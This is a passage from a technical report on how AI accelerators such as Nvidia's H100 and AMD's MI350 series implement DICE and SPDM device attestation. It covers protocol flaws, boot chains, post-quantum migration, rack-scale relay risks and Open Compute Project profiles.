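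The virtual machine has to trust the Secure Processor as well as the accelerator, because the Secure Processor passes on the accelerator's evidence and controls its access to memory. The firmware flaws described earlier, which exposed AMD's attestation keys, show that this trust can be misplaced even when the accelerator is sound.

### Support in operating systems and firmware

Operating systems have taken longer to support these features than standards bodies took to define them. *SEV TIO* (Kardashevskiy, 2024), presented at a Linux developers' conference, described AMD's plans for Linux while several basic questions were still open, including how much the operating system inside the virtual machine needs to know about the process.

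Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added common code for setting up PCIe link encryption through a platform's security firmware. AMD's implementation was the first. Its developers left the full process of attaching devices to confidential virtual machines for later releases.

DMTF's *libspdm*, the open-source reference implementation of SPDM, is built as part of Nvidia's open Linux GPU driver. EDK II, a widely used code base for PC and server start-up firmware, also includes it, as does Arm's software for managing confidential virtual machines. In June 2026, the project still listed support in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware for BMCs, as planned work. The OpenBMC design would make certificates and measurements available through Redfish.

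So an accelerator may support SPDM while the server around it can't use every feature. A buyer who wants TDISP needs support in the processor, the accelerator, the hypervisor and the virtual machine's operating system.

### A flaw between two secure modes

SPDM borrows much of its session design from TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects websites, but has more modes and more complicated rules for transcripts. The IETF invited researchers to analyse TLS 1.3 during its design, and the researchers caught several potential flaws. The only public security analysis of SPDM before 2023 was a three-page threat model.

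*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) provided the first formal models of SPDM 1.2's three handshake modes and examined the main security properties of each. A mode that is secure by itself can still fail if an attacker mixes its messages with those of another mode. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), by the same researchers, addressed this problem by modelling the full protocol, including how its key-exchange modes interact. They used Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks by someone who controls the network and tries to prove that none exist.

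According to an announcement from the cryptology research association IACR (2024), researchers using Tamarin found that an attacker on the network could completely break the authentication of SPDM's pre-shared-key mode by mixing it with another mode. They carried out the attack on libspdm and reported it to DMTF, which registered it as a vulnerability with a severity of 9 out of 10. The researchers also proposed a fix and proved that the corrected protocol has no attacks of this kind. DMTF adopted the fix in both libspdm and the standard.

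One change listed in DMTF's change log for version 1.3 may be part of this fix. PSK sessions now start their key derivation from a salt of 0xFF bytes instead of zeros, so the two kinds of session derive different keys even if everything else is the same.

The proof covers a model of SPDM 1.2 in which the cryptographic algorithms are unbreakable. It doesn't cover features from later versions or coding mistakes in a particular device.

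CVELogic's *CVE-2023-31127* reproduces a DMTF advisory about such a mistake in libspdm. An attacker could bypass mutual authentication by starting a session in one mode and completing it in another. The session hashes should have failed to match, but libspdm didn't detect this. The flaw affected only devices that supported both kinds of session with mutual authentication. DMTF fixed it in version 2.3.1. Mend.io's entry, *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), gives a publication date of 8 May 2023.

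This may well be the flaw found with Tamarin, since both involve mixing session modes in libspdm. If so, the advisory understates the problem by describing only an error in the code. Manufacturers can write their own SPDM software from the specification, so fixing libspdm alone wouldn't have protected them.

### Checking devices at start-up

If a server authenticates its devices only after the operating system has loaded, a malicious device can act before then. The prototype in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* moves the check into UEFI, the firmware that starts most PCs and servers. The firmware authenticates each PCIe and USB device when it finds it, and the device authenticates the firmware in return. A device that fails authentication stays switched off while the firmware is running.

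The researchers tested four cases in an emulator:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved firmware and devices | the system booted normally |
| Altered firmware | the emulator stopped before running it |
| Firmware signed with an unknown key | the emulator stopped before running it |
| Devices without an accepted certificate | the firmware disabled all of them |

In the last case, the operating system couldn't load because its drive was one of the disabled devices. None of the four cases included a device with a valid certificate but altered firmware, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the system would use SPDM measurements.

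The researchers also booted the system 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it. SPDM raised the average number of processor instructions by about 13%, from 10.2 to 11.5 billion, and cycles by about 8%. They estimated that SPDM adds 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per boot, depending on the processor's speed.

These figures come from emulated devices, so they leave out the time a real chip needs to sign and the delays of a real bus. The paper says no SPDM hardware was commercially available, but Nvidia's documentation for its networking chips contradicts this. The protection also ends with the firmware, because Linux has no record of which devices failed and could switch them on later.

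### Larger keys and signatures

A large enough quantum computer could break both the Diffie–Hellman exchange and the elliptic-curve signatures that current chips use. An attacker can record encrypted sessions now and decrypt them once such a computer exists, but forged signatures would work only against verifiers that still accept the old algorithm then.

SPDM 1.4 can replace the Diffie–Hellman exchange with ML-KEM. The requester creates a temporary key pair and sends the public half. The device generates a random value, wraps it with the public key, and returns the result. Both sides then compute a 32-byte shared secret, and the rest of the key derivation is unchanged. In rare cases their secrets don't match, so the next encrypted message fails and the requester must start again.

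For signatures, the device can use ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. The next table compares P-384 with the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

| | P-384 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, each direction | 96 bytes | 1,568 bytes (ML-KEM-1024) |
| One signature | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes (ML-DSA-87) |
| Public keys and signatures in six certificates | about 1.2 KB | about 43 KB (ML-DSA-87) |

The last row uses six certificates because BlueField-3's chain has that many. With the largest SLH-DSA signatures, the same chain would be about 300 KB. Older certificate messages use two-byte length fields, which can't describe more than 64 KB, so DMTF added larger fields in SPDM 1.4.

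Software support is uneven too. The libspdm code can use all three post-quantum algorithms through the OpenSSL cryptographic library, but not through Mbed TLS, a smaller library designed for embedded devices.

### Why old chips are hard to upgrade

A manufacturer may be able to add ML-KEM to an existing chip with a firmware update, if the chip has enough memory. The identity key is harder to replace because the code that derives it and signs the next certificate is often in ROM, and because the manufacturer certified the key at the factory.

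The main obstacle to moving an existing DICE chip to quantum-resistant signatures is certifying the new key. The UDS is less of a problem because it is a random secret rather than an elliptic-curve key, and the hash functions that derive other secrets from it resist quantum computers much better than elliptic-curve signatures do. Updated firmware could derive an ML-DSA key from its CDI, but that key would need a certificate, and the chip's existing identity key signs with P-384. An attacker who can forge P-384 signatures could forge that certificate and substitute their own ML-DSA key.

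The manufacturer could certify the new key directly, but it would first need to know that the key came from a genuine chip. It could bring the chip back to a trusted site, or check with the old key if nobody has broken P-384 yet. New chips can avoid the problem by starting with a post-quantum identity, and designs such as Caliptra include hardware for this.

SPDM has no hybrid mode, so a requester has to connect twice to get both a P-384 and a post-quantum signature, and SPDM itself doesn't combine the two results.

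ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA don't rely on the mathematical problems behind Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, so a breakthrough against those problems wouldn't necessarily weaken these algorithms. But owners of accelerators with a P-384 identity in ROM may not be able to switch to a post-quantum identity without replacing the chips.

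## How Nvidia GPUs use DICE and SPDM

Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, a mode meant to hide a customer's code and data from the company that runs the server. Before sending anything secret, the customer has to check the GPU. The H100 derives its attestation key much as DICE prescribes and reports its measurements over SPDM. Nvidia has published overviews, patents and some source code, but these leave many technical details unspecified. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account, pieced together from outside Nvidia by researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University.

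### How the researchers reconstructed it

Gu and colleagues added logging code to Nvidia's open-source kernel drivers to follow the drivers' exchanges with the GPU. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its GPUs, is closed-source, so they replaced a cryptographic library it uses with a version that recorded each call. They also captured certificates and attestation reports, and compared their findings with Nvidia's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its software could attach only one to a confidential virtual machine, so their results describe a single GPU.

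This method shows what passes between the host and the GPU, but not what happens inside the GPU, where the firmware is closed. The researchers captured the certificates and session keys, so the evidence for those is strong. They had to rely on patents, talks and forum posts to infer what each processor inside the chip does, so the evidence for that is weaker.

### From power-on to running firmware

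Besides the processors that do the customer's calculations, an H100 has several small control processors. An Nvidia engineer gave their boot order in a forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

| Order | Processor | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | external root of trust (a separate Microchip controller, on boards that have one) | guards the card's flash memory and checks the FSP's firmware |
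| 2 | Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | starts from ROM inside the GPU and checks the GSP's first firmware |
| 3 | GPU System Processor (GSP) | sets up and manages the GPU, and answers SPDM requests |
| 4 | Secure Processor (SEC2) | checks and decrypts commands and data from the host |

The FSP's ROM checks the FSP's firmware too, so on a board with the external chip that firmware has to pass twice.

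The GSP's firmware normally comes with Nvidia's driver, which runs on the host side, inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describe the same basic sequence:

1. The driver waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot.
2. The driver places two firmware images in unprotected memory. The first is the GSP's FMC, and the second is GSP-RM, the resource manager that then runs the GPU.
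3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the FMC's address, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies the FMC, checks its signature and starts it.
5. The FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

A malicious host can alter the images while they are in unprotected memory, but the altered code should then fail the signature check. The host also supplies the public key, so the FSP must verify that it is Nvidia's. Otherwise, an attacker could supply a different key and a matching signature. The FSP probably compares the key with a value built into the chip, but the Linux documentation doesn't describe this step.

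It is unclear what FMC stands for. Gu and colleagues expand it as "first mutable code", the older DICE term, but the Linux documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", after a family of Nvidia control processors. The keys are better evidence than the name that Nvidia GPUs use DICE.

### The identity key and the attestation key

During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. According to Gu and colleagues, this certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, which nobody can change. The GPU combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a separate attestation key. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key to sign its reports.

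A GPU with different measured firmware gets a different attestation key, which follows the central idea of DICE. The identity key doesn't depend on the FMC, much as in Google's profile. The factory certificate therefore stays valid after an ordinary driver update, even though the FMC comes with the driver.

Gu and colleagues couldn't see the exact derivation or check whether the GPU hides the fused secret before the FMC starts, as DICE requires for the UDS. If the FMC could read the secret, a flaw in one release could expose the attestation keys for every other release on that GPU.

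Public sources also differ on which processor signs the report. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 talk at an Nvidia conference in which the FSP handles attestation, and Nvidia patents in which SEC2 does. They conclude that SEC2 generates the report and that only SEC2 can read the identity key. But the engineer on Nvidia's forum wrote that the GSP has one partition for handling SPDM messages and another for signing them. The claim that only SEC2 can read the key is also hard to reconcile with the key's certificate, which belongs to the GSP's boot ROM.

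Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not affect security, because both are in the trusted part of the GPU. That is right for a customer who trusts the whole GPU. An outside reviewer would still need to know which one is used, because any firmware that can use the signing key could forge a report, so the reviewer would have to inspect that firmware first.

### Five certificates and 64 records

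The verifier normally runs in the same virtual machine as the driver. It collects five certificates, one fewer than the BlueField-3 chain has.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Root | the driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | the driver |
| Provisioner | the driver |
| Device identity | the GPU |
| Attestation | the GPU |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It checks the signatures in the certificate chain and queries Nvidia's revocation service to check whether each certificate is still valid. It then requests a report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key.

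The report has 64 measurement records. Each one contains its format, its size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also has an opaque data block, which identifies the driver release and the VBIOS (the firmware in the card's flash memory). SPDM allows such a block but doesn't define its contents.

The verifier uses these two identifiers to fetch two reference integrity manifests (RIMs) from Nvidia, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS. It checks the signatures on both, combines their reference values into one list, and compares it with the records. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results the verifier can return, includes a check that the two manifests don't both supply an active value for the same record. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

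An old driver or VBIOS release can pass this comparison because the verifier fetches the manifest for whichever release the report identifies. Unless Nvidia has revoked a certificate involved, a match shows only that the GPU runs the release named in its report. A customer who wants recent firmware has to set a minimum version and compare it with the driver and VBIOS versions in the verifier's result.

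For its network chips, Nvidia publishes a table explaining each measurement. Gu and colleagues describe the H100's records in general terms but don't say what each one covers. A verifier can detect that a particular record, such as record 30, has the wrong value, but without Nvidia's explanation, the customer can't tell whether the cause is altered code or a harmless setting.

### Linking the certificate to the report

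The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier (FWID) in the certificate chain matches the one in the report. This exposes malicious firmware that reports the approved firmware's identifier, because the firmware can't change its own certificate.

Nvidia lists this match as a separate result in version 3.0 of its claims, so a customer using that version can see whether this check failed. In version 2.0, the match was part of the overall result for the certificate chain.

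The match only shows that the certificate and the report agree. Malicious firmware could report its own identifier truthfully and falsify the other measurements. To catch this, the verifier must also compare the identifier with a reference value. Nvidia's claims don't list that comparison separately, though one of the 64 records may cover the same code. Secure boot gives some protection, because the FSP should reject an FMC that Nvidia hasn't signed. The remaining danger is that an attacker could take over a genuine but flawed FMC.

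### The session between the driver and the GPU

The H100 first uses SPDM during boot, before GSP-RM starts, to set up an encrypted session with the driver. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, the driver encrypts every later boot command, so almost everything else depends on this session. After boot, the verifier uses SPDM again to authenticate the GPU and check its measurements.

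The driver therefore agrees on keys with a GPU that nobody has fully authenticated yet. In Nvidia's *SPDM Object Module*, part of the open driver's source code, the function for checking the certificate chain always returns "true". According to a comment in the code, the verifier is responsible for this check. The driver also doesn't request a summary of the measurements during the key exchange. A successful session therefore doesn't prove that the GPU is genuine, and the customer should send nothing secret until the verifier has finished.

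The GPU can safely exchange keys before the verifier checks its certificate chain, as long as the verifier later approves the same chain that the GPU used for the exchange. The driver's code has a place to store this chain, but a malicious driver could give the verifier a different one, so the customer has to trust the driver as well.

The driver allows one Diffie–Hellman session and no pre-shared-key sessions, so the attack on SPDM's pre-shared-key mode described earlier shouldn't work against it. Once the session is open, the driver can retrieve the export master secret, which SPDM provides for uses outside its own messages. It can do this only once, and the code then erases the secret from the SPDM session's memory.

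The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the session:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | commands, small memory transfers and reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | commands and data for SEC2, including orders to erase memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | larger transfers of code and data |

The H100 has eight logical copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each has four keys, one for each direction for ordinary programs and one for each direction for the kernel. The virtual machine encrypts data with one of these keys and puts it in a shared buffer, and the GPU then copies and decrypts it. Each channel also increments a counter for every message, so old encrypted data will fail verification if the host replays it.

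### Where the session's protection ends

Gu and colleagues found gaps in how Nvidia's software uses these keys. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP, but leaves the queue's headers and pointers in plaintext. By changing the pointers, a malicious host might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task are unprotected. The researchers described these as possible weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia.

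The researchers also tried to read all of the GPU's control registers from the host, 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. The researchers couldn't tell whether those 1,042 values were harmless, because Nvidia doesn't publish what each register does.

Attestation can't reveal gaps like these. They are part of the approved design, so a GPU that has them still passes every check.

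### Which parts are standard

The H100 follows the standards most closely in the messages it sends and its general method of deriving keys. Nvidia made many of the other design choices itself.

| Step | From DICE, SPDM or another standard | Nvidia's own |
|---|---|---|
| Loading firmware | DMTF's MCTP transport | the message format and loading procedure |
| Attestation key | DICE's method of combining a secret with measurements | the exact derivation and the processor that uses the key |
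| Certificates | X.509, with a last certificate that the device signs itself | the levels above it |
| Session | SPDM key exchange, using DMTF's libspdm | the 44 keys and their uses |
| Report | SPDM's signed measurements | the meaning of the 64 records and the opaque data |

A general SPDM tool could check the signature on an H100 report, but it would need Nvidia's documentation and manifests to evaluate the GPU's state.

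### What the "driver" measurement covers

One of the two manifests is for the driver, so a customer might assume that attestation checks the driver on the host. A developer who was studying the H100 made this assumption too. The developer had changed Nvidia's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and loaded it for another experiment. The GPU still passed attestation. The developer asked why in a forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

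According to the reply, the driver measurement covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures that firmware along with its VBIOS and fuses, and signs the results. Nvidia's GPU attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. The developer had changed the driver but not the firmware it loads, so the measurements stayed the same.

A malicious kernel driver could do serious harm without affecting the GPU's report. The driver has the secret from which all 44 session keys derive, and could copy that secret to memory the host can read. The host could then decrypt the customer's model on its way to the GPU.

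The customer therefore has to check the driver through the processor's attestation, which can cover the virtual machine's software. For this, the developer suggested two Linux features, IMA, which measures files as the system uses them, and dm-verity, which detects changes to a disk image. Intel, which runs its own attestation service, similarly says that trust in the GPU depends on the processor's protected environment. A valid GPU report alone doesn't show whether the software sending data to that GPU is safe.

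### When a memory repair looks like tampering

Genuine GPUs have also failed attestation. Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, can use HBM3, fast memory in the same package as the GPU chip. When Nvidia's diagnostics find a faulty memory channel in certain Hopper GPUs, they can permanently disable it by programming fuses, so the GPU can keep working normally and the owner doesn't have to return it.

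But the repair changes the GPU's hardware measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, drivers before version 550.127.05 didn't recognise the new values, so attestation failed with a measurement mismatch. The advisory's title gives a range ending at version 550.90.12, but its list of five affected drivers also includes 550.113. Nvidia says the failures are not a security vulnerability and tells owners to upgrade.

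The check worked as designed, since the hardware had changed and the reference values didn't allow for it. But tampering could produce the same error, so a dishonest provider could blame any mismatch on a memory repair. Before accepting that explanation, the customer should install a fixed driver and repeat the check. If the GPU still fails, the known problem with repaired memory no longer explains it.

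### Blackwell and attestation outside the host

Nvidia added attestation to its GPUs gradually. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, had SPDM only as a proof of concept, according to a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* When the reply was written, Hopper was effectively the only generation that supported SPDM.

The Linux kernel documentation describes one boot sequence for both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, and SEC2 isn't involved in it. However, Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that, from Blackwell onward, SEC2 can also start the GSP. The driver may support more than one arrangement, so Blackwell products may not all have the same root of trust.

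Nvidia's release notes for its trusted-computing software describe a single-GPU mode for both Hopper and the Blackwell B200. Gu and colleagues cite notes for Nvidia's 590 driver, under which both generations still moved encrypted data through shared buffers instead of directly accessing a virtual machine's private memory.

The checks described so far are in-band, because they go through the driver. On boards with an external root-of-trust chip, the chip also answers SPDM requests out-of-band, so an operator can query it without entering a customer's virtual machine. But the chip attests only to itself and the contents of the flash memory. It doesn't cover the firmware that the driver loaded onto the GPU at the last boot, so it can't replace the GPU's own report.

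The other chips in a server report their measurements in different ways.

| Part | SPDM version | How a verifier reaches it | What signs the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.1 or later, since it supports sessions | through the driver | the GPU |
| NVLink switches in a GB200 system | 1.1 | through the BMC or the switch's management software | an external root of trust beside each switch chip |
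| NVLink 6 switch, ConnectX-7 to -9, BlueField-3 | 1.1 at introduction | through MCTP | a root of trust inside the chip or outside it |

The SPDM commands that Nvidia lists for its network chips let a verifier authenticate the chips and read their measurements, but none of them opens an encrypted session. Newer versions of SPDM are coming. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that ConnectX-8 omits its unused entries 19 to 49 under SPDM 1.2 and later.

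Nvidia lists five separate external roots of trust for a single switch tray in a GB200 system, which uses Blackwell GPUs. They cover the BMC, a programmable chip, the processor's start-up firmware and each of two switch chips. The BMC collects their five reports and provides them through Redfish. A complete check of the tray also needs evidence from a TPM, which covers the operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings. A verifier has to get that evidence through the switch's own management software.

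### Binding the parts of a rack together

On an H100 server, the GPUs exchange data through NVLink connections and switches. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's first multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for performance reasons, not traffic between GPUs. Someone with access to the NVLink connections could read or change that data even if every GPU had passed attestation. Nvidia planned to add NVLink encryption with Blackwell.

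Vera Rubin NVL72, the next system in the series, combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one rack with ConnectX-9 network chips and NVLink 6 switches. Nvidia says its confidential computing covers the whole rack. According to VentureBeat, this includes encryption on every connection between the processors and GPUs and throughout the NVLink network.

Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a June conference talk on attesting such a rack as one system. They said Nvidia was extending attestation to new kinds of devices and to out-of-band checks. One of the unsolved problems they listed was how to bind separate parts together so that an attacker can't relay or substitute evidence.

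A dishonest operator could use a relay attack to hide one altered GPU in a rack with 71 good ones. When the verifier challenges the altered GPU, the operator forwards the challenge to a genuine GPU in another building and returns that GPU's answer. All 72 reports are valid, have the right nonces and match their reference values. The operator might instead use substitution, replacing a good GPU with an altered one after the check.

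As with a single chip, the altered GPU can't read a session that the driver set up with the genuine one. But the other 71 GPUs also send data over NVLink, and the session doesn't protect that traffic. Encrypting NVLink protects it only if each GPU can confirm that the key at the other end belongs to a part the verifier has approved. Otherwise, a GPU could set up an encrypted connection to the altered one.

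A verifier can also check how the parts are connected. Nvidia's GPU claims include an optional list of the physical interfaces between a GPU and its NVLink switches. In the server that Gu and colleagues used, all eight H100s connect to the same four switches. If seven GPU reports list those four and the eighth lists different ones, the eighth probably came from another machine. The verifier would also need matching identifiers from the switches to confirm that they are the ones it checked.

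An operator could still relay reports from a complete, genuine machine elsewhere, and the reported connections would all match. To prevent this, the verifier must link the GPUs and switches to the processor that runs the customer's virtual machine, for example through the encrypted sessions. This is harder with an external root of trust, such as the chip beside a GB200 switch. That chip signs a report on the firmware in flash memory, which alone doesn't prove that the switch chip is genuine or is running that firmware.

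Nertney and Gilson also pointed to inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. Policy matters more as the number of parts grows. If one GPU in a thousand had a legitimate repair that its reference values didn't cover, about 7% of racks with 72 GPUs would contain at least one. Requiring every part to pass would reject all of those racks, but allowing one failure per rack would accept a rack with one GPU that had been tampered with as well as a rack with one that had been repaired.

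Nvidia supplies one set of reference values for both switch chips in a GB200 tray because they should run the same firmware, but their versions can briefly differ during an update. The verifier's policy must specify whether to reject the tray when this happens or wait and check again.

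## Which other AI accelerators implement the standards

Outsiders can check an H100 using Nvidia's open driver code, certificates and signed manifests, although Nvidia doesn't explain every measurement. There is much less public evidence for AMD's GPUs. AMD claims that its Instinct MI350 series uses DICE, but its data sheet and product brief give none of the details a verifier would need.

The table below grades the evidence. "Technical documentation" means an outsider could use the documentation to build at least part of a verifier. "Product claim" means sales literature mentions the feature without explaining how to check it.

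| Accelerator | DICE | SPDM version | In-band access | Out-of-band access | Reference values | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | key derivation follows DICE | 1.1 or later | yes, through the driver | only to a separate root-of-trust chip, on boards that have one | yes, in signed manifests | technical documentation |
| AMD MI350X, MI355X | claimed | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | product claim |
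| AMD MI350P | claimed | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | product claim |
| AMD MI455X (MI400 series) | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | product claim of "device-level attestation" |
| AMD Alveo MA35D (video card) | not stated | not stated | not stated | yes, over a management bus | file format described | technical documentation, but for unsigned measurements |

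A product marked "Not stated" may still have the feature. The table doesn't cover accelerators from Intel, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Huawei, Cerebras or Graphcore, which isn't evidence for or against DICE or SPDM in those chips.

### What AMD claims for the MI350 series

In its May 2025 data sheet for the MI350X, AMD says that secure boot and a secure update process help ensure that only trusted firmware runs, and that "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" verifies that the GPU is authentic. The data sheet gives no further detail about attestation. AMD (2026) describes the MI350P, a version of the GPU on a standard PCIe card, in almost the same words.

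AMD describes DICE as a way to establish authenticity, and secure boot as the check on firmware. In a full DICE design, the certificates would also report the firmware's measurements. Under AMD's description, a GPU could prove that AMD made it without reporting which of AMD's signed firmware releases it runs, even if that release were old and had a known flaw.

AMD doesn't define "platform-level" either. It uses the phrase for both the MI350X, which sits on a base board with seven other GPUs, and the MI350P, which is a single card. A controller on the board that checks all eight GPUs could therefore explain the phrase only for the MI350X. The phrase might instead mean that the server's BMC checks each card, or that the DICE identity belongs to a separate controller next to the GPU. In the latter case, the evidence would cover the GPU only indirectly, as with Nvidia's external root-of-trust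 chips.

To check an MI350 GPU, a verifier would need at least:

- AMD's root certificate and the format of the certificates below it
- the protocol and route for requesting evidence
- the meaning of each measurement
- reference values for approved firmware

The data sheet and the brief contain none of these. The server's owner could find out a little by experiment. Every SPDM device must respond to GET_VERSION, so the owner could send that request over the management bus and, if the GPU responded, query its capabilities. A tenant normally has no access to that bus.

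In the MI350P brief, AMD also advertises confidential computing for customers who pair the card with EPYC 9005 processors and use AMD's encrypted virtual machines. AMD doesn't say whether the virtual machine attaches the GPU through TDISP or exchanges encrypted data with it through a shared buffer, or how the customer would get the GPU's evidence. In the small print, AMD adds that some of its technologies need third parties to enable them, that features can vary by operating system, and that buyers should confirm features with the system's manufacturer.

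### What the MI400 generation adds

AMD (2026) promised "advanced security" when it launched the MI400 series. Its brief on Helios, the rack-scale system for the MI455X, lists "device-level attestation". Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs as other security features of the series.

It's hard to tell how much of this is new. AMD had already claimed secure boot and some protection for the links between GPUs in the MI350 series, and the MI350P brief mentions encrypting GPU communication.

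The change from "platform-level" to "device-level" could be significant, because it suggests that each GPU produces its own attestation report. In a rack, a verifier has to find one altered GPU among many good ones, and a single report for a whole board might not identify it. The change could also just be a different copywriter's choice of words. As with NVLink, encrypting the links helps only if each GPU can confirm that the one at the other end has passed attestation.

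### Why missing documentation doesn't prove a missing feature

AMD's data sheet for the MI350 series indicates that the GPU supports attestation, but the table of specifications and features at the end of AMD's technical paper on the MI350 architecture has no entry for DICE, SPDM or attestation. The table is long and includes details from memory error correction to maximum power, so a reader who relied on it could conclude that the GPU has no attestation.

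A manufacturer may also give the details only to large customers, under non-disclosure agreements. That would let a cloud company check the GPUs it buys, but its tenants would have to rely on the company's check.

Companies that design chips for their own data centres have even less reason to publish. The maker of such a chip also operates it and can keep the reference values in-house. The evidence for these chips therefore tends to be indirect:

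- **Google's TPU and Microsoft's Maia.** According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, both companies aimed to put Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, into their own silicon in 2024. That was a plan, and it doesn't establish that any TPU or Maia chip contains Caliptra.
- **Meta's MTIA.** Meta has helped to write common requirements for the GPUs it buys. Nothing obliges it to apply them to a chip it builds for itself.
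- **Amazon's Trainium.** Amazon rents these chips out through its cloud service, AWS. A tenant who wanted to check one would need AWS to pass on the chip's evidence, as well as reference values from the same company.

Intel, Huawei and Cerebras sell accelerators to customers who run the hardware themselves and so have a stronger case for asking for documentation. Taking part in standards work doesn't replace that documentation. For example, an Intel engineer contributed to the Open Compute Project's attestation specification, but this doesn't show that Intel's Gaudi accelerators or data-centre GPUs follow it.

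In 2023, Vaswani and colleagues described an early confidential-computing prototype for Graphcore's IPU, an AI processor. Confidential computing requires some form of attestation, but not necessarily DICE, because a chip can instead sign with a fixed key from the factory.

### How little "supports SPDM" can mean

AMD does publish detailed SPDM documentation for a different product, the Alveo MA35D video processing card. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, the chipmaker AMD bought in 2022, lists the card's commands, explains its measurements and describes how to make a CoRIM file of reference values. It is in some ways a better guide than Nvidia's public material on the H100, but the evidence it describes is far weaker than the H100's.

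A small controller on the card answers four of the seven requests in a full SPDM exchange: the three that negotiate the connection, and GET_MEASUREMENTS. It can't supply certificates or answer a challenge. It also can't sign its measurements, so its MEAS_CAP value is 1.

The card stores an active and a backup copy of each of five programs, so it has ten measurable firmware images. For example, entry 13 is the hash of the first copy of the controller's own firmware. Without a signature, replaced firmware or a fake card could return the approved hash, and the BMC's check would pass. The measurements are therefore useful mainly for finding cards that missed an update.

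A general-purpose SPDM tool would run into other problems with this card. If it requested all the measurements at once, which SPDM allows, the card would return an error, because it reports them only one at a time. The card also announces SHA-384 as its measurement hash but calculates the hashes with SHA3-384, a different algorithm with an output of the same length. A tool that used the announced algorithm to hash a genuine firmware image would get a different value from the card's and might reject the card.

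Nvidia's network chips also "support SPDM", but they answer all seven requests and sign their measurements. A buyer who sees only that phrase in a brochure can't tell whether a device does both.

### The Open Compute Project's profiles

Large data-centre operators have tried to reduce this variation through the Open Compute Project (OCP). An OCP profile requires some of the features that SPDM makes optional. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023) defines a profile for server components in general, and *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues), a draft, defines one specifically for accelerators. Six employees of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google wrote version 0.5 of that draft.

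The next table compares the two profiles with the MA35D and with Nvidia's network chips as Nvidia documents them.

| | MA35D | Nvidia network chips | General OCP profile (v1.1) | OCP accelerator draft (v0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM version | not stated | 1.1 | 1.2 or later | 1.1 or later |
| Certificates and challenge | no | yes | required | required |
| Signed measurements | no | yes | recommended | required |
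| Fresh measurements on request | not listed | not listed | required | required |
| Owner can install certificates over SPDM | no | not listed | required | listed under SPDM 1.2 |

The MA35D fails both profiles. Nvidia says it based attestation in its network chips on OCP guidelines, which is a looser claim than conformance. As documented, the chips don't fully meet either profile. Their SPDM version is below the general profile's minimum, and Nvidia doesn't list the flag for fresh measurements. The accelerator draft wasn't written for network chips, so they don't have to meet it.

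The profiles contain some inconsistencies. Palmer and colleagues' summary requires devices to answer with signed measurements, but their capabilities table says only that devices "should support" signing. The accelerator draft settles this by requiring a MEAS_CAP value of 2. However, its overview lists SPDM 1.2.1 or later, while its detailed requirements accept version 1.1, so two manufacturers could read the draft differently and both believe they comply.

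The last row of the table matters most to cloud operators that want to give each chip an LDevID, the owner-certified identity described earlier. The operator sends GET_CSR, and the chip returns its public key in a form ready for certification. The operator then signs a certificate for that key and installs it with SET_CERTIFICATE. Palmer and colleagues require the vendor to have endorsed the key first, so the operator can confirm that the chip is genuine before enrolling it.

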